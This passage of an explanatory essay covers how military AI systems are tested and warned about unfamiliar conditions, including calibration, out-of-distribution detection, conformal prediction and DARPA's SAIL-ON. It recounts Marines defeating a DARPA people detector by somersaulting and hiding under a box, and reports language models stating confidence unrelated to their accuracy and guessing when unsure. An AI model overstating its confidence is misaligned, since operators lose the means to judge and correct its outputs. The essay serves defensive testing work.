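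But the record is long enough to rule out the rate seen in the games. Suppose there have been ten serious crises between nuclear powers since 1949, none of which led to nuclear use. By the arithmetic used for a run of tests without a failure, that record can't exclude a risk of about 25 per cent per crisis. But if the risk had been 95 per cent each time, the chance of getting through all ten would have been about one in ten trillion. Real crises are less severe on average than Payne's scenarios, but the gap is too large for his figures to be read as estimates of how people would behave.

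A more basic problem is that none of these experiments tests whether a model can predict what a real government will do. They mostly measure what a model does when it plays a leader, and Payne's forecasts show how well models predict other models.

### What would validate an adversary model

To properly test a model that predicts an opponent's responses, an agency would record the model's probability for each possible response before the opponent acts, then compare these probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The model should score better than both human analysts and a simple rule such as "the opponent will do what he did last time".

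Suppose an agency monitors a rival for 100 months and the rival attacks in one of them.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0099 |
| 30% in the month of the attack, 3% in the others | 0.0058 |
| Always 3% | 0.0103 |

The second forecaster is clearly the best and the third is the worst, but they differ in only one month. A hundred months of data therefore contain only one case that separates a useful warning from a useless one, and a forecaster could easily get that case right by luck.

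The agency can't simply make up for this by testing a language model on old wars, because the model's training data probably includes how they ended. If it "predicts" the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, it may be reproducing published history. The right answer is also unknown for many crises. Historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed in 1983, and the Soviet archives that might settle this remain closed. Even new cases can be ambiguous. If a warning leads a government to reinforce its border and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have prevented the attack.

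Exercises can supply some of the missing cases. An army could have officers play the opponent, let them study the model's earlier forecasts, and reward them for misleading it. This would test whether the model copes with deception and adaptation, though the officers might still think more like their own army than the enemy's.

Adversary models are easiest to check where the same opponents act often and the results soon become known. Each time network defenders block a route, they see how intruders respond, and border agencies can record where smugglers go after a new checkpoint opens. Analysts could use those records to measure how quickly a model's accuracy declines once opponents adapt to it, but not to determine whether the model could predict a government's decision to go to war.

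## Recognising situations the system was not built for

In a trial for Squad X, a DARPA programme that developed sensors and robots for infantry squads, a team spent six days training a people detector on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the robot carrying the detector stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding a fir tree in front of him.

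Phil Root told this story to Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes his account. DARPA (2018) names Root as the programme's manager, so he should know what happened, and he had no obvious reason to invent a story in which the programme's robot failed. However, the account is still his recollection, and no test report appears to be public. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson describes an early prototype test and says that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment.

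### Why explanation and prediction are not enough

The Marines created a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Snow in Ukraine unintentionally caused one for Maven's detectors. Novelty is a narrower idea. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a test of physical reasoning, defines it as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in a system's model of the world, the definition that DARPA's researchers adopted. The Squad X detector had been trained only on people walking, so it had, in effect, a built-in assumption that people approach upright and on foot.

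More training would have helped with somersaults, but nobody can list every trick in advance. Steven Walker, then director of DARPA, said in 2018 that covering every eventuality in training was "ultimately impossible". A system therefore needs a way to report that its training may no longer apply, and to abstain (decline to answer or pass the case to a person).

A faithful explanation would not have provided this. The detector reported nobody, so the squad had no flag to ask about. If someone had asked, the true answer would have been that nothing in view looked like a person walking. Good predictions would not have helped either. The Marines walked during the six days used for training, so a world model trained on the same days might have forecast their movements on those days very accurately.

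### Calibration error

If C is a system's stated confidence, perfect calibration means that

P(right | C) = C

so that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. To measure how far a system falls short, testers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a vehicle detector produces 1,000 flags.

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
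|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of flags, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. An engineer could reduce it to zero by making the software display 90 instead of 95 and 60 instead of 70.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence figures useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error. This detector is right 78 per cent of the time, so it could attach "78 per cent" to every flag, but that wouldn't help a reviewer decide which ones to check first. The Brier score, which was also used to measure the forecasts of attacks, would reflect this loss of information, worsening from 0.156 to 0.172.

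Calibration measured in a test also holds only under similar conditions. If Shaya's radar network had still displayed 91 per cent confidence in new scenes, where it was right only 23 per cent of the time, its calibration error would have been 68 percentage points.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A low confidence score from the detector is the easiest warning sign to use, but unfamiliar objects often don't get one. Most classifiers divide 100 per cent among the labels they know, so they may give most of that total to one known type of vehicle when the vehicle is of an unknown type. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical classifier that assigns an image of a new disease to a disease it already knows.

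A better method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers in one of its later layers. An engineer stores these lists for the training pictures, then measures the distance from a new picture's list to the nearest stored ones. She chooses a threshold by measuring this distance for a few thousand ordinary pictures that the network did not train on. If 99 per cent of them lie within a distance of 9, the software can warn the operator about any picture further away. About one ordinary picture in a hundred will also trigger the warning.

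This might have caught the somersaults. It would probably have missed the box, which looked ordinary and was strange only because it was crossing a traffic circle. To notice that, a system has to predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what does happen. Holder and colleagues describe several systems that work this way, including HYDRA, which monitors its own behaviour for departures from its predictions and then searches for changes to its model that would account for them. The comparison has to be frequent, because over a long rollout the model's own errors build up and look like novelty.

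Both methods can raise an alarm over harmless changes. Airwars warns that military anomaly detectors may struggle to tell threats from ordinary variation in the environment. Neither method would catch an out-of-date record like the one for the school in Minab, because an entry for a naval facility looks much like any other.

### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. If an army accepts an error rate of 10 per cent, the set should include the right label at least 90 per cent of the time.

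1. Its testers collect 99 pictures of vehicles that someone has identified on the ground. The detector must not have trained on them.
2. They run the detector on each picture and calculate a score, s = 1 − (the probability that the detector gave to the true label). A high score means that the detector did badly.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest. For n cases and an error allowance α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
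4. For each new picture, the software works out the score that every possible label would have if it were the true one, and keeps the labels that do not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 20 per cent. If it gives a picture 55 per cent for "launcher", 40 per cent for "goods lorry" and 5 per cent for "bus", it keeps "launcher" and "goods lorry". Because two labels remain, the software can pass the picture to a person.

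The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α = 0.90

The guarantee holds for any detector, however opaque or bad, though a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets. The proof assumes only that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label if that score is among the 90 smallest, which happens 90 times in 100 (ties can only raise this figure).

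The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases. With only ten launchers among 10,000 lorries, the software could leave "launcher" out of the set for all ten and still give correct sets for 99.9 per cent of the vehicles. The testers can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for launchers, if they have enough identified pictures of them. In the original lorry case, the detector gave "launcher" 92 per cent and "goods lorry" 8 per cent, so the set would wrongly be {launcher}. The guarantee allows for such mistakes, and the output would not show that this was one.

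Suppose the testers have done all this with 99 launchers and got the same threshold, and the enemy then disguises his launchers with side panels and tarpaulins. In 60 out of 100 pictures of disguised launchers, the detector gives "launcher" less than 20 per cent. The sets for those 60 pictures leave out the right label, so coverage for launchers falls from 90 to 40 per cent. The proof no longer applies because the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. When a new score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it tends to come near the top. If the disguise were so good that every new score was higher than all 99 old ones, coverage would be zero.

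The software would keep displaying {goods lorry} with a 90 per cent guarantee. Testers could restore the guarantee by recalculating the threshold from pictures of disguised launchers, but it would last only until the enemy changed the disguise. Some versions of the method raise the threshold after every mistake and lower it after every success, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target even when conditions change. These versions work only if someone soon finds out what each picture really showed.

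### When to pass a case to a person

A system should refer a case when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of review and delay:

q × L > C

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and C is the cost of having a person check, including whatever harm the delay does. Take network defence software that cuts off computers it suspects of being under an intruder's control.

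| | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of review and delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 5% | 2 hours' work | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Cut it off |
| Hospital server | 5% | 200 hours' work | 10 hours | 1 hour | Refer |

The software's confidence score is the same in both cases, so using a single confidence threshold for every case would be a mistake. With an incoming missile, even a short delay can do so much harm that the system should act despite a substantial chance of error. Review also prevents only some of the losses, so if reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions, the left side of the formula should be half as large. The rule can add referrals but can't remove a legal duty, such as the duty to verify a target.

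The system's estimate of q is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where it matters most. When the distance test or a failed prediction raises a warning, a sensible design would replace that estimate with a pessimistic one. If this raises q for the laptop to 50 per cent, the expected loss becomes an hour and the case goes to a person.

### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

DARPA (2019) announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which aimed to build systems that detect a sudden change, identify what has changed and adapt quickly without engineers retraining them. DARPA's reasons included surprise actions by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. The programme ran until 2023.

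Researchers who design both a system and the surprises used to test it can prepare the system for those surprises, perhaps without meaning to. SAIL-ON therefore had ten teams build systems and six other teams evaluate them, and the evaluators kept the surprises secret. Most tests used games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. By the end, each system had to cope with eight types of novelty in three such settings and a military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess. An opponent might use a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap places, or every piece might move forward one square every three turns.

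In a typical trial, a system played a series of games, and at some point the evaluators changed the rules without warning. They recorded whether the system detected the change, how many games that took, whether it had raised a false alarm before the change, and how well it played afterwards. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports mid-programme results for one system that played Monopoly against three standard opponents. The results came from an evaluator that DARPA funded separately.

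| Change to the game | Changes detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% |
| New class of thing, hard version | 48% | 29% |
| New attribute, medium version | 90% | 94% |
| New attribute, hard version | 75% | 62% |
| New representation, hard version | 32% | 82% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. The system missed two thirds of the changes in the last row but won more often than in the normal game. It detected almost half of the changes in the second row but won only 29 per cent of those games, when four equally good players would each win 25 per cent. Rival systems detected at most 24 per cent of the second-row changes, yet the best of them won 43 per cent of its games.

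Holder and colleagues, who include a DARPA official, likewise found across the whole programme that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, because some systems worked in a way that the change didn't affect. Identifying the kind of novelty did not significantly improve adaptation either. They also found that systems that act can probe a new situation, whereas those that only classify pictures have to ask someone for the right labels. Humans still did better than the AI systems in the Angry Birds tests. The researchers' overview gives no full table of results, and they acknowledge that keeping the novelties secret makes the findings hard for outside reviewers to verify.

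A game-playing system does not need to detect a change in its situation if it still performs well. A commander would still want to be warned of the change, because a system that has handled one change may fail at the next, and its good results would give the commander no reason to expect that.

SAIL-ON's military test rewarded caution. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), a system scored 1 for success, 0.5 for recognising the novelty and aborting the mission, and 0 for failure. A system would therefore get the highest average score by continuing whenever its chance of success was above 50 per cent. Failure could include friendly casualties, so most commanders would probably want a much higher threshold.

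### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage, but it generates that number as text, just as it generates the answer. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often its own answers are right. It also cites evidence that models' self-assessments get worse under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data.

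ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was correct. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model knows its limits better.

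Smaller models can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the average confidence stated by the models it audited was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7 per cent of the time.

The problem may lie partly in how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they are right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it and is, in effect, an unfaithful explanation. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training can improve stated confidence. It reduced a model's calibration error from 38 to 5 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The model still got most answers wrong, but now usually gave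 low confidence when it did. Nobody seems to have shown that such gains hold when models work with intelligence reports, or when an opponent plants misleading ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn OpenAI's earlier argument that common tests reward guessing into a formula. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with a probability p of being right should answer only when

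p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

When there is no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), as in most popular tests, any guess is worth making. If the penalty is raised to L = 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. They report that the models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better to decline every question. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that more than one in ten of the answers a model chose to give was wrong. The researchers also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice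 and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors but also lost some correct answers, so it lowered scores on an ordinary accuracy test and raised them when wrong answers carried a stated penalty.

Training can also give models an incentive to admit when they don't know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

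Some public rankings now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, introduced an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In autumn 2026, the company listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 out of a possible 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but an index of only 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22 per cent wrongly and declined about 10 per cent, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two times out of three. Those are good results on difficult questions, but an analyst who needs to know which answers to check can't rely on the model to decline when it doesn't have the right answer.

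### Warnings that people ignore

Critics of this reporting object that people stop reading warnings that are usually false. Suppose a system makes 5,000 nominations a day, ten of them in conditions it was not built for. A test that flags eight of those ten and 1 per cent of the others produces about 58 warnings, 50 of them false. After a few weeks, a reviewer may well ignore every warning, because she would be right to do so about 86 per cent of the time.

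The objection is a good reason not to add another pop-up to a crowded screen, but it is less convincing against warnings that change what the system does. Software that holds a flagged nomination until someone has checked it doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing a warning. At four minutes each, checking 58 nominations would take one person just under four hours. If the test flagged 10 per cent of ordinary cases instead of 1, checking would take about 34 hours a day, and commanders would soon demand an override. Engineers can reduce the load by grouping warnings with the same cause, so that a snowfall produces one warning for a whole region instead of hundreds, and by ranking the remaining warnings by expected loss.

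A system that gives no warning when it may be wrong is also risky. The Patriot crews who were trained to trust the system had too few reasons to doubt it. But an opponent can exploit a cautious system as well as a confident one. If the system stops when inputs look strange, the opponent can send cheap decoys to overload the reviewers, or make real targets look strange enough to delay an attack on them. Testers should therefore measure how well the system and its reviewers perform together when someone deliberately triggers warnings.

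### Testing after deployment

Tests before deployment can't include a disguise that nobody has thought of yet, but regular checks afterwards can limit how long such a disguise works. Suppose about 90 per cent of a detector's flags have been correct, and every week the army checks a random sample of 50 of its flags. If only 38 are correct one week, somebody should find out what has changed, because an unchanged detector would do that badly or worse only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

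Staff must check a random sample of flags, because if they check only the doubtful ones, they will miss a change that makes the detector confidently wrong. They must also use a separate source to find out whether each sampled flag was correct. This is easy if the flag concerns a laptop, but often impossible if it concerns a building that no longer exists.

Checking the system's flags would never have revealed the Marines, because they didn't trigger any. An army also has to look at some of the footage in which the system found nothing, but missed people may be so rare that a sample of a few hundred frames contains none. It is more efficient to send people to try to get past the system and reward them for succeeding, as Root's team did on the seventh day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the military operates in an inherently adversarial environment, where people can always evolve. An army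 therefore needs to repeat the exercise after each retraining, preferably with Marines who did not help train the detector and have had time to study it.
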